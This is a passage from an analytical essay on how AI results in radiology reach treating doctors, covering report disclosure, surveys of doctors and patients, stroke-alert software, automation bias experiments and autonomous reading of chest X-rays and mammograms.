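| Software's own output | Three candidate spots, scored 37%, 22% and 8% | – |
| Marked copy in the PACS | Outlines around two spots, with 37% and 22% beside them | The 8% candidate, which fell below the display threshold |
| Findings | "3 mm bulge on the left middle cerebral artery, probably an aneurysm, less likely an infundibulum" | The program's name, its scores, and the 22% spot, which the radiologist judged to be a normal branch |
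| Impression | "Probable 3 mm aneurysm of the left middle cerebral artery. Repeat MRI in one year." | The other possible explanation |
| Neurologist's letter | "MRI showed a small aneurysm, repeat in a year." | The word "probable", the diameter and the artery |
| Family doctor's problem list | "Cerebral aneurysm" | The planned scan |

Each step makes sense on its own, because a summary has to drop things. But a doctor who reads only the last line can't tell that the radiologist was unsure, or that a program drew attention to the spot. They would have to go back to the report to estimate the risk of rupture, which depends partly on size, and open the PACS to learn about the software.

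The record contains even less about a negative result. If the software marked nothing and the report describes normal arteries, the record doesn't show whether any program ran or, if one did, whether it looks for aneurysms.

Disagreements between the software and the radiologist usually go unreported too, and many patients would object to that. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at one centre, 201 of 222 patients (90.5%) wanted doctors to explain fully why their reading differed from the software's. The paper notes that some of the patients' preferences conflict with what most radiology departments do.

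One reason for this is that mentioning AI could make reports less clear. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Belgian doctors, including five radiologists and four urologists, for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. One radiologist feared that mentioning AI would "add confusion to the clarity of our report". The Munich aneurysm study supports this worry, since the experts there rejected most of the software's marks. Reports that explained every rejected mark would contain more text about harmless spots than about disease.

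Radiologists have more reason to record a disagreement with the software when they hesitated, or when the software will probably mark the same spot again next year. With a one-sentence note, the next radiologist would not have to settle the question again, and the neurologist would know that the decision was close.

*The IMAGE Statement*, a proposed guideline for publishing clinical images, asks authors to name any AI tool they used on an image and to state its purpose and how much it contributed. If journals adopt this rule, they may require more disclosure than medical care does, and readers of a published case could learn more about the software's part in a diagnosis than the treating doctor did.

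### A survey of 1,253 French doctors

How much these losses matter depends on which parts of a report doctors read and how they use them. For *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026) asked doctors in France 20 questions about CT and MRI reports. They sent the survey to 16,983 doctors between July 2023 and February 2024, and 1,253 (7.4%) answered. About 15,000 of the doctors they approached belonged to a Facebook group for French residents, which may explain why 70.5% of respondents were under 35 and just over half were still in training.

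| Usual way of reading | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The findings, depending on the conclusion | 31.8% |
| The entire report | 28.5% |
| The conclusion only | 17.4% |
| The images only, without the report | 9.9% |
| Varies with the situation | 12.5% |

Kassab and colleagues add the first two rows together and conclude that 60.3% of doctors frequently read the whole report. That figure is generous, because doctors in the first row read the conclusion (called the impression in American reports) before deciding whether to read the findings, and they may stop there if it is reassuring. Together with the doctors who never read further, they could make up about half of all respondents.

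When the doctors scored each section of the report, 81% said they always read the conclusion and 37.5% said they always read the findings. For the section on technique, which describes how the hospital did the scan, 42.8% gave the lowest possible score.

More than half of the doctors (55.7%) copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word into the patient's record. Another 39.5% reworded or shortened it, and 4.8% didn't take it into account. Copying was most common among emergency doctors (88.9%). It was also more common among doctors in training (66.1%) than among senior doctors (43.7%), so the overall figure is probably too high for French doctors as a whole.

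When the radiologist suggests further imaging, 21.8% of respondents always follow the advice and 64.6% often do. In the Munich experiment with false marks, trainees using the software recommended an extra MRI for many harmless spots. If such a recommendation reaches the final report, the treating doctor will probably order the scan.

About 7% of the doctors surveyed admitted making a medical error because they hadn't read a report carefully enough, and another 38.8% weren't sure whether they had. The figures are self-reported, and Kassab and colleagues caution that doctors may overestimate how rigorously they read.

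The survey also asked about preliminary reports, which a resident writes and a senior radiologist later validates. Of the respondents, 14.8% treat such a report as final, 34.1% use it but call the resident with questions, and 1.7% don't use it until the senior has validated it. According to the paper's abstract, the largest group, 49.3%, wait for the senior radiologist before making a decision, but according to the results section, they take the report into account while they wait, which could include acting on it.

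The paper's tables don't resolve this. They list 514 doctors, 41% of the sample, under an answer about waiting for validation, but the counts for all the answers to that question total only 961. The safer conclusion is that many doctors are more cautious with a preliminary report and a substantial minority are not.

None of the survey's questions was about AI, so it can't show whether doctors would read a report differently if they knew software had drafted it. But doctors who don't know have no reason to change their habits. If a false sentence from an AI draft stays in the signed conclusion, about half of these doctors would copy it into the record unchanged. If the findings contradict the conclusion, many would never see the contradiction.

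Some doctors look at the scan themselves. Surgeons were much more likely than other doctors to read only the images. The paper gives the share of surgeons who did this as 28.0% in the text but 33.9% in a table. A surgeon who opens the scan may notice a finding that the report leaves out.

Pictures in the report could give other doctors a small part of that ability. In the survey, 63.3% wanted reports always to include key images, a few selected pictures of the main findings, and about 60% said these strengthen their confidence in the radiologist's conclusion. A key image lets a neurologist see the bulge that the report describes. It can't show an abnormality that was missed, because someone has to find the abnormality before selecting a picture of it. Kassab and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could insert the images automatically. If the same program identified the abnormality and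 chose the picture, a convincing picture could make doctors more likely to believe a mistaken finding.

### When agreement is only one check

The woman's aneurysm may eventually appear in the radiologist's report, the neurologist's letter and the family doctor's notes. The value of these entries as evidence depends on whether each doctor looked at the scan themselves, though they look like three opinions either way.

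Suppose three readers each miss 10% of aneurysms, and their misses are independent, so that one reader's miss makes the others' no more likely. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of aneurysms. If the second and third readers copy the first, all three miss the same 10% that the first reader misses.

Most real situations lie between these extremes. Let p be the share of aneurysms that each reader misses when working alone, and k the share of cases in which each later reader simply adopts the first reader's answer. The share that all three miss is:

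p × (k + (1 − k)p)²

| How often the later readers copy | Missed by all three, per 1,000 aneurysms |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| In a quarter of cases | 11 |
| In half of cases | 30 |
| Always | 100 |

If the second and third readers copy an earlier reading in only a quarter of cases, the three together miss about ten times as many aneurysms as three independent readers would. They still miss far fewer than one reader alone.

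Readers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 aneurysms are obvious and the other 100 are almost invisible on the scan. Three readers working separately will find the same 900 and miss the same 100. For the same reason, a second opinion at another hospital may add little if both hospitals rely on similar software.

In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, focus group participants said an independent medical assessment was important for trusting an AI diagnosis. When a radiologist starts from the software's marks or draft, the assessment is only partly independent, and a neurologist who reads the resulting report adds no further check of the images.

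The neurologist has evidence that the radiologist lacks, including the patient's symptoms, the physical examination and other test results. This evidence can expose errors that conflict with what the doctor observes. The invented chest X-ray draft put the fluid on the wrong side of the man's chest. A doctor who examines him, or uses ultrasound before inserting a needle to drain the fluid, has a good chance of noticing. The same draft left out a 12 mm nodule in his lung. A nodule of that size usually causes no symptoms and can't be felt or heard, so the examination would give the doctor no reason to doubt the report.

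Patients now read radiology reports too. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients saw 44% of reports before the doctor who had ordered the scan. It also describes how Morris Panner, the president of the imaging company Intelerad, loaded his own scan results into an AI program and got the answer that in general he looked fine. A program that reads only the report can restate the radiologist's findings in simpler language but can't reveal anything the radiologist missed, though the patient may take its answer for a second opinion.

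### Relying on an expert's word

Philosophers use the term testimony for knowledge that people get from what others tell them. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we are entitled to believe a witness because experience has taught us that such reports usually match the facts. In 1764, Thomas Reid wrote that people naturally believe what others tell them and don't first need experience to justify this trust. He thought we may believe a speaker until we have a reason for doubt.

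John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that an expert has that evidence. A neurologist relies on a radiologist in this way for most scans. This is not careless, since a neurologist who interpreted every scan alone would probably make more mistakes.

On Hardwig's account, the neurologist's trust is only as well founded as the radiologist's reasons for the finding. A radiologist who wrote "no aneurysm" after searching every artery has the evidence for it. But if the radiologist left that sentence in the software's draft without searching, the neurologist is unknowingly relying on the software.

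In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists several kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use to decide whom to trust, including an expert's credentials, possible biases and record of past success. He also considers how many other experts agree, but points out that a follower who would repeat whatever a leader says adds no support to the leader's claim. The calculation with three readers illustrates this numerically.

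A radiologist's past record matters to treating doctors. In the French survey, senior doctors gave the radiologist's name an average importance of 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.40 among doctors in training, and surgeons rated it higher than other specialists did. Kassab and colleagues link this to experience and to local networks of trust. A surgeon who has relied on one radiologist's reports for ten years has learned from operating how often they are right. If the radiologist then starts editing AI drafts, her record is a less certain guide to her new reports, and the surgeon cannot tell from the reports that she has changed how she writes them.

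When the way reports are produced changes, Hume would want the surgeon to learn from new experience how often they are right, while Reid would let the surgeon keep trusting them until there was a reason for doubt. But the surgeon is unlikely to find such a reason if the report leaves out the software's role and any disagreement with it.

### What the signature vouches for

A signature identifies the person responsible for the report. *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, a handout for patients, says that radiologists who use AI are still responsible for reading the images and deciding what they see. A treating doctor can't tell from this duty how thoroughly the radiologist read a particular scan.

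Before AI drafts, the way a radiologist worked gave the treating doctor some assurance on this point. A radiologist who dictated "no pneumothorax" had to at least think of a pneumothorax, even if a template supplied the words. The signature meant roughly "I looked at these images, and this is what I found." Under an AI draft, it may mean "I compared this text with the images and saw nothing to correct." The second can be just as reliable if the radiologist searched the whole scan, but the treating doctor can't tell from the signature whether they did.

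Templates, dictation software and residents' drafts had already made a radiologist's signature weaker evidence that the radiologist had searched the scan. A senior radiologist who signs a resident's report is approving text they didn't write, as with an AI draft. But the French hospitals tell the treating doctor when a resident's report is still preliminary, and the doctor can call the resident who wrote it. An AI draft normally stays inside the radiology department until the radiologist signs it, and the treating doctor can't ask the software why it described the heart as normal.

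### The comparison with laboratory tests

Doctors have long relied on instruments whose workings they can't inspect. Few family doctors, for example, could explain how a laboratory analyser measures potassium in blood. If that is acceptable, perhaps they don't need to know about AI used in a report either.

For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists from hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all with experience of AI. Five thought that patients needn't be told about AI as long as a radiologist had reviewed the result, and compared AI to the image processing that patients never hear about. A patient in Koshmanova and colleagues' study said that he doesn't ask plumbers which tool they use. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* finds no precedent for asking patients' permission before using a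 diagnostic technology, although it argues that doctors should be open about AI.

A treating doctor can use a neural network's results sensibly without understanding the network, just as with a laboratory test. But a laboratory test comes with other safeguards that make up for the doctor's lack of understanding.

Laboratories run control samples with known values through the same analyser as patients' samples. Many also take part in outside schemes that send every laboratory the same unidentified sample and compare the results. A laboratory can learn from these checks how much its results typically vary. The treating doctor receives the name of the test, a number with its unit, and usually a range of normal values.

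A doctor who knows a test's error rates can decide whether a negative result is good enough to rule out a disease. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a blood clot, and a test with a specificity of 80% comes back negative. If the test's sensitivity is 90%, the chance of a clot falls to about 3%. If its sensitivity is 60%, the chance is still about 11%, and the doctor may want another test. The doctor can't do this calculation properly for a scan report that rules out a clot, because the report doesn't give the sensitivity of the radiologist and the software working together. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft requires accuracy figures, but they are for the software alone and go to the radiologist.

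Repeating an AI reading is also a weaker check than repeating a blood test. A doctor who doubts a potassium result can send a fresh blood sample, and an error in the first test may not recur. If a hospital runs an unchanged program on the same scan again, it will usually get the same result, right or wrong. To check that result, the doctor would need a new scan or a reader who hasn't seen the software's result.

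A stored test scan is a poor substitute for a control sample, because the program may read it correctly every morning even after a change in the scanner's settings has made the program less accurate on new patients.

Part of this criticism also applies to reports written without AI, which never came with an error rate either. In Munich, radiologists working without the software had missed most of the definite aneurysms in one group of patients, and the doctors who received those reports had no way of knowing. AI does change the pattern of errors, because a program has the same weakness at every hospital that uses it, while individual radiologists tend to have different ones.

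Radiologists also know more about their scanners than treating doctors know about AI. One person interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues accepted the comparison between AI and the physics of MRI and CT, but only because radiologists understand enough physics to recognise when something has gone wrong. A treating doctor who doesn't know that AI was used can't suspect it when a result looks odd.

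### Who wants to be told

Briody, Singh and colleagues at Beaumont Hospital in Dublin published the largest of the surveys on disclosure, *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, in June 2026. They asked patients at one hospital whether doctors should inform them when AI is used to interpret their scans. Of the 1,034 patients who answered the question, 993 (96.0%) said yes, according to AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*.

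More than half of the patients (53.4%) preferred to have this in writing, and 33.6% preferred it verbally. The published summary describes both as forms of consent, while AuntMinnie describes the written form as communication. The difference matters because a hospital can inform patients with a printed notice, but consent means that they can refuse. Taking part was voluntary, and 85.4% of the patients were white Irish, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

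It is also easy to say yes in a questionnaire, and longer conversations produce more varied answers. Some of the patients whom Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed saw AI as the doctor's own tool and did not want to hear about it. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

*Implementation of AI in radiology* (Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 169 German doctors who refer patients for scans, out of 453 invited. They were 68 internists, 60 general practitioners and 41 surgeons. When asked what would most influence their trust in AI, 56.3% chose transparency, 25.0% chose clear rules on liability and 11.7% chose data protection.

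This is weak support for labelling reports. In the survey, transparency meant an explanation of how the software works and disclosure of its training data, and a one-line note in a report would provide neither. The researchers also didn't measure how much experience the doctors had with AI, and most of the hospital doctors among them were junior, so many may have been describing what they would want from tools they had never used.

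### A proposed scale from 0 to 5

Bergui and Stecco, in *Standardizing disclosure of artificial intelligence in radiology reports*, propose a scale modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the radiologist writes the report |
| 1 | Checks grammar or inserts standard phrases |
| 2 | Turns the radiologist's key points into full sentences |
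| 3 | Drafts a complete report from the images for the radiologist to validate |
| 4 | Finalises routine reports, some of which radiologists audit |
| 5 | Handles the whole process under a radiologist's supervision |

A footer might then read "Level 2: draft from key findings, radiologist-approved". This is short enough to fit into any report and distinguishes software that tidies up sentences from software that interprets the scan.

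However, the scale has a serious gap because it ranks software mainly by how much of the report it writes, while most tools hospitals use mark or measure things without writing text. A radiologist might look at an aneurysm program's marks and then dictate her report without help. None of the six levels clearly describes that report, even though the marks may have changed her diagnosis. Level 3 also does not distinguish a draft she compared with every image from one she approved after a glance.

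Bergui and Stecco suggest that a disclosure could include a confidence score, such as a 90% probability that a lesion is benign. But some programs, such as the Lausanne aneurysm model, give scores that aren't true probabilities. A radiologist can compare the score with the image, but a family doctor who reads "90%" in a report will probably take it literally.

### What a doctor could do with a label

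A neurologist might receive a brain MRI report marked "AI-assisted, radiologist-approved". She could call the radiologist, ask for a second reading or order another scan, but the note gives her no more reason to do so for this patient than for any other. If most reports carry the note, she will soon stop noticing it.

Such a note could even mislead her. In Aidoc's preliminary study, CT reports that radiologists wrote with the company's drafts contained fewer important discrepancies than other reports. If that result holds up, a doctor who trusted labelled reports less would distrust the better ones. Koshmanova and colleagues found that patients forgave errors by AI less readily than errors by doctors, so some patients might also reject a correct result because of the label.

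More specific information could change a decision. If a report gives the volume of a patient's hippocampus along with the program's name and version, the neurologist can check whether last year's figure came from the same software. If it didn't, she knows not to treat a small drop as shrinkage. If the radiologist notes in the report that he was unsure about a spot the software marked, she can ask a specialist to look at it. One focus group participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to know whether AI had found a given abnormality.

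Labels are also useful when no radiologist has read the scan. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends that hospitals label these reports as AI-generated and let patients opt out. A doctor whose patient keeps coughing after a "normal" X-ray could then ask a radiologist to read the scan.

In the French survey, doctors' responses to preliminary reports suggest that they pay attention to such labels. They know from the word "preliminary" that a check is still to come, and many said they wait for it or call the resident. Emergency doctors were more likely to treat the report as final, perhaps because their patients can't wait. A note about AI on a signed report is different because the radiologist's check is supposed to be complete, so the doctor has nothing to wait for.

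The position of the label also matters. Many of the French doctors ignore the section on technique, where a program's name would naturally go, and they may overlook a footer too. A note in the conclusion would reach more of them, and those who copy the conclusion would also copy the note into the patient's record. But conclusions have little room, so it would make sense to reserve them for information that could affect treatment, such as an unresolved disagreement.

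The surveys covered what patients and doctors want, but none tested whether a label improves decisions. Bergui and Stecco call for pilot studies to find out whether disclosure makes care safer. Such a study could give treating doctors the same set of reports, some with known errors, and randomly vary whether each report had no label, a general note about AI, or specific details about what the software did. The researchers would then count how many errors the doctors questioned and how many correct reports led to a needless call or scan.

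## AI results that reach treating doctors without a radiologist's check

Some AI results reach the treating doctor before a radiologist has looked at the scan. Software can send a stroke alert to a neurologist's phone or draw a box on an X-ray that an emergency doctor is reading. A radiologist normally reads these scans later, sometimes after treatment has begun. With autonomous reading, no radiologist checks the result.

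### Stroke alerts on the team's phones

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries, and a common cause of stroke. Doctors can treat it with thrombectomy, in which they pass a thin tube into the artery and pull out the clot. The treatment works better the sooner it starts. According to *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a randomised trial, hospitals lose time recognising the few patients with a blockage among the many they see, and then bringing several teams together.

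Suppose a man with sudden weakness on one side arrives at a hospital and has a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries after an injection of dye. The scanner sends the images to AI software, which looks for a large artery where the dye stops. If the software detects a possible blockage, it moves the scan up the radiologist's queue and alerts the stroke team. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes one such product, made by Viz.ai, that sends the alert to the team's smartphones. The neurologist looks at the images, compares them with the man's symptoms and calls the specialist who would remove the clot. If the hospital doesn't do this procedure, called a thrombectomy, she starts to arrange a transfer. The radiologist may not have read the scan yet because he is still busy with another patient's.

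In the randomised trial of 243 patients treated with thrombectomy over a year, treatment started 11 minutes sooner with the software, a useful gain when hospitals aim to start within 90 minutes of arrival. Other studies have compared treatment times before and after a hospital introduced the software. In one of 262 patients, cited in the review, treatment at the main stroke centre began 15 minutes sooner afterwards, and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reported faster treatment, among 222 patients. One of its researchers works for Viz.ai.

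The before-and-after figures are less reliable than the trial's because other things changed at the same time. For example, both studies ran through the Covid pandemic. *VALIDATE* (Devlin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics have faulted earlier studies for this design and for their small numbers, although thousands of hospitals have adopted such platforms. The products also combine a detector with a messaging app, so some of the time saved may come from the whole team seeing the same images at once, which a hospital could arrange without AI.

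All three studies counted only patients who had a thrombectomy. If the software missed a patient's blockage and doctors found it too late to treat, that patient would not appear in the results. The studies can therefore show that patients who had the procedure got it sooner, but not whether more or fewer patients missed out on it.

### When the alert is wrong or doesn't come

In a hypothetical example, 200 patients with a suspected stroke have a CT angiogram, and 20 of them have a blocked large artery. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would send 18 correct alerts and 18 false ones. It would send no alert for the other 164 patients, two of whom have a blockage.

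Several people have a chance to catch a false alert before it leads to the wrong treatment. The alert interrupts the team, who then look at the images and usually see that the artery is open. The disruption is greater if they can't tell on a phone screen and move the patient to another hospital as a precaution. Even then, the specialist injects dye into the arteries at the start of the procedure and would see that there was no clot to remove.

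When the software doesn't flag a scan, it gives nobody a reason to look at it, and the scan may wait behind the 36 that were flagged. In this example, the software is right about 162 of the 164 patients it doesn't flag, so a team that has used it for a year will have learned to find the absence of an alert reassuring.

The FDA authorised these tools only for prioritising scans, and it reminded healthcare providers of this limit in a 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. It wrote that reports from real-world use suggested some providers might not know about the limit. Radiology Business quotes the letter's warning of "misdiagnosis resulting in patient injury or death". A patient may have a blockage even if the software flags nothing, and some tools don't cover every artery in the brain. According to the FDA's recommendations, reproduced by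 the research firm Hayes, a doctor who specialises in imaging still has to read every scan the software doesn't flag.

The agency repeated its reminder about computer-aided triage (CADt) devices in July 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, Dr. Vivek Bansal attributes any over-reliance to teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with very little time. A written reminder does little to ease that time pressure. It would help more if the app showed "analysis complete, radiologist's reading pending" for an unflagged scan, so the team would know that a radiologist had yet to check it.

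### Software for emergency and family doctors

Emergency doctors often look at an X-ray themselves and start treatment before the radiologist's report arrives. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that in February the FDA cleared qXR-Detect, AI software from Qure.ai, to support emergency and family doctors as well as radiologists. The software draws boxes around suspicious areas on chest X-rays and sorts them into six groups, such as lung, bone and hardware. The article, which relies on the company's account, reports that the product met its tests' success criteria but gives no accuracy figures.

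When an AI draws a box around a possible abnormality on a scan, a radiologist can often dismiss it on sight because she has seen thousands of harmless shadows in the same place. A family doctor can look inside the box too, but may have to choose between trusting it and ordering another scan. If the AI draws no box, the family doctor is also less able than a radiologist to search the image herself.

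Some software leaves more of the interpretation to the doctor. CXR-AID, a Fujifilm product that the University of Tokyo Hospital has used since April 2023, checks X-rays for lung nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax. It colours the suspicious area but doesn't show which of the three it has detected. The doctor has to identify the finding from the X-ray, and the three need very different treatment.

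### How well non-radiologists resist wrong advice

An American experiment published in 2023 suggests that treating doctors' knowledge of a patient only weakly protects them from a misleading AI result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues gave hospital clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

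Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% if it also explained its prediction. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased to be consistently wrong about certain kinds of patients lowered accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations to the biased model raised accuracy only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way.

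The loss from the biased model (11.3 points) was about four times the gain from the ordinary one (2.9 points). On these figures, software without explanations would do more harm than good if it was biased for more than about one patient in five. This threshold is rough, because the clinicians were answering a survey and could not ask a patient further questions. But they were also under no time pressure, and time pressure is expected to worsen automation bias, according to an editorial published with the study.

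Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays and, in some British hospitals, also interpret them. Each participant judged three randomly chosen arm or hand examinations, first without AI, then after seeing a heatmap, and finally after seeing the software's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The software was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations used. The table gives the radiographers' accuracy before any AI feedback and after all of it.

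| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 44.3%, then 57.3% | 50.5%, then 65.2% |
| Software wrong | 59.0%, then 49.4% | 68.6%, then 64.3% |
| Changed their mind after seeing its answer | 32.7% | 19.3% |

When the software was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Both groups were initially more accurate on the examinations that the software got wrong than on those it got right. The people and the software were therefore making different mistakes, which is when a second reader is most valuable. The students lost much of that advantage by changing correct answers. The software's stated confidence did not help in spotting its errors, as it was 99.3% for one of the wrong answers.

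These losses are uncertain because the paper reports a statistically significant gain when the software was right but no significant change when it was wrong. More than two-fifths of the participants viewed the X-rays on a phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation, which helps explain why the students did no better than chance without AI. The experiment also used deliberately weak software, so it is better evidence about who changes their mind than about how often AI misleads people at work.

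The participants' average trust in AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. But they had just seen software that was wrong almost half the time, and few family doctors would get that warning from a product in daily use.

### Collapsed lungs in intensive care

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax on supine chest* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), three residents and three specialists in intensive care at the University of Tokyo Hospital looked for pneumothorax on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. These doctors would treat the condition themselves. Pneumothorax is hard to see in this position because the air around the lung collects at the front of the chest, where it leaves little trace on the image. The researchers used CT scans taken within six hours of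 the X-rays as the reference standard.

The doctors judged each X-ray without AI and then immediately again with CXR-AID's heatmap. The table lists their results without AI first. A pneumothorax more than 35 mm deep usually needs a chest tube, while doctors can often just watch a smaller one.

| | Software alone | Residents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pneumothoraces found | 61.0% | 46.8%, then 57.3% | 65.6%, then 68.0% |
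| Those over 35 mm found | 97.4% | 71.4%, then 88.9% | 94.4%, then 97.2% |
| Unaffected sides cleared | 94.3% | 96.7%, then 96.2% | 90.9%, then 95.6% |

The software helped the residents most with the pneumothoraces that needed treatment. But they found fewer of these with the heatmap than the software did alone, which suggests that they sometimes dismissed correct marks. Each doctor read a different selection of X-rays, so the two detection rates aren't strictly comparable.

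Nakamura and colleagues didn't separate out the cases in which the software was wrong. The residents' rate on unaffected sides hardly changed, which suggests that false marks didn't often mislead them, but the software falsely marked only 19 of the 340 unaffected sides, most often because of a skin fold.

Missed disease is a greater concern. The software found only 44.9% of the smaller pneumothoraces and 37.5% of the air in the lower part of the chest. A small pneumothorax can grow quickly in a patient on a ventilator, and the researchers warn doctors not to rule one out on the basis of a blank heatmap. The doctors in the experiment searched each X-ray before they saw its heatmap, a safeguard that a resident on a night shift doesn't have if both appear together. The experiment stopped at the diagnosis, so it can't show whether any patient would have been treated differently.

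### Setting a threshold for "normal"

Autonomous reading gives the treating doctor even less information, because the doctor receives only a report that the scan is normal. The software scores each scan for how likely disease is, and reports the scan as normal if the score falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, researchers run the software on past scans from patients whose outcomes they know, ideally with several years of follow-up to catch disease that everyone missed at the time. They look for the highest threshold that leaves acceptably few patients with disease below it, then test it on new scans.

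The table shows three possible thresholds for an invented group of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer.

| Threshold | Mammograms cleared | Cancers among them | Share of cleared mammograms that are cancer-free | Share of all cancers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 1 | 99.97% | 1.7% |
| Middle | 6,000 | 3 | 99.95% | 5% |
| High | 8,000 | 9 | 99.89% | 15% |

The last column is more informative than the fourth, where every threshold looks safe because cancer is rare. Even if the software cleared mammograms at random, 99.4% of them would be cancer-free. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one spares the radiologists another 2,000 mammograms but also clears six more cancers, or one for every 333 additional mammograms.

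Radiologists would also have missed some of these cancers, so the fairest count of the software's misses includes only cancers they would have found. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study that compared software with radiologists on past mammograms from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. The researchers concluded that the software could have cleared many women without missing any cancer that radiologists had detected, and that this might halve the radiologists' workload.

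A test must include many cancers to show that software rarely clears a scan with cancer. If software clears none of the 300 cancers in a test, the true share it would clear could still be as high as about 1%. A score threshold that works at one hospital may also not work at another. The University of St. Gallen summarises a study in which the same software gave different distributions of scores on different mammography machines. The researchers recommend a separate threshold for each machine, and warn that even this may not be enough if the software was not properly trained for that machine.

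### How much work it saves

Another review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, cites a simulation in which software cleared the normal mammograms, recalled the suspicious ones and left the rest to a radiologist. The workload fell by 62.6%, with 25.1% fewer false positives and a sensitivity no worse than the radiologists'. In *Radiologists and AI*, the journalist Erik Ridley describes a similar arrangement, which researchers from the Berlin company Vara and two hospitals tested on nearly 1.2 million past mammograms. The software wrote the reports for examinations that were very likely normal and referred the others to a radiologist.

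These were reconstructions from past examinations, so no radiologist worked with only the remaining mammograms. In the invented example with the middle threshold, cancers would make up 1.4% of those mammograms instead of 0.6%. With cancers less rare, radiologists might miss fewer of them but recall more healthy women.

European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. If software clears a share t of them and r radiologists read each of the others, the share of readings saved is:

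1 − (1 − t) × r/2

If AI clears 60% of mammograms without a radiologist, the programme saves 60% of its readings when two radiologists read the rest and 80% when only one does. A programme that keeps at least one radiologist on every mammogram can save no more than half. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (the GEMINI study) modelled two arrangements of that kind. One saved 44% of the workload but missed one cancer that routine double reading had found, while the other saved 37% and missed none. The case for clearing mammograms without any radiologist therefore depends on how much more work it saves than keeping one radiologist on every mammogram.

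That saving may be a smaller share of radiologists' total work than of their screening work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, puts the time for reading a screening mammogram at 30 to 60 seconds. At 45 seconds, two radiologists would need a combined 250 hours to read 10,000 mammograms each, and letting AI clear 6,000 of them would save 150 hours. The study found that halving the readings would have only a low to moderate effect on the overall workload at Norwegian breast centres, where radiologists also examine women with symptoms and women recalled after screening.

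### ChestLink and Vara

Chest X-rays were the first scans that AI was cleared to read without a radiologist. In 2022, the company Oxipit announced that its program ChestLink had received this clearance in the European Union, as The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports. ChestLink issues reports only on X-rays it classifies as normal. According to the article, such programs are contentious, and radiologists had spent years resisting efforts to automate parts of their work.

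Breast screening followed four years later. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that its software had received a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. The certificate covers organised screening, in which a programme invites women without symptoms. If the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, it may report the mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read all the remaining mammograms.

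A second program, ATMON, sets the threshold for each site and monitors the mammography machines and daily results for changes. If either moves outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every mammogram. This monitoring covers the site as a whole, and no person sees the individual mammogram, though Vara presents it as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. The daily results also can't include a cancer the software has just missed, because it would normally be found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

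The certificate allows Vara to sell this way of working across Europe, but whether screening programmes can use it depends on national guidelines. Neither the announcement nor a longer post by Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, names a programme that uses it. Muff writes that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". Vara says more than half of Germany's screening programme already runs on its software. However, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that a binding German guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently.

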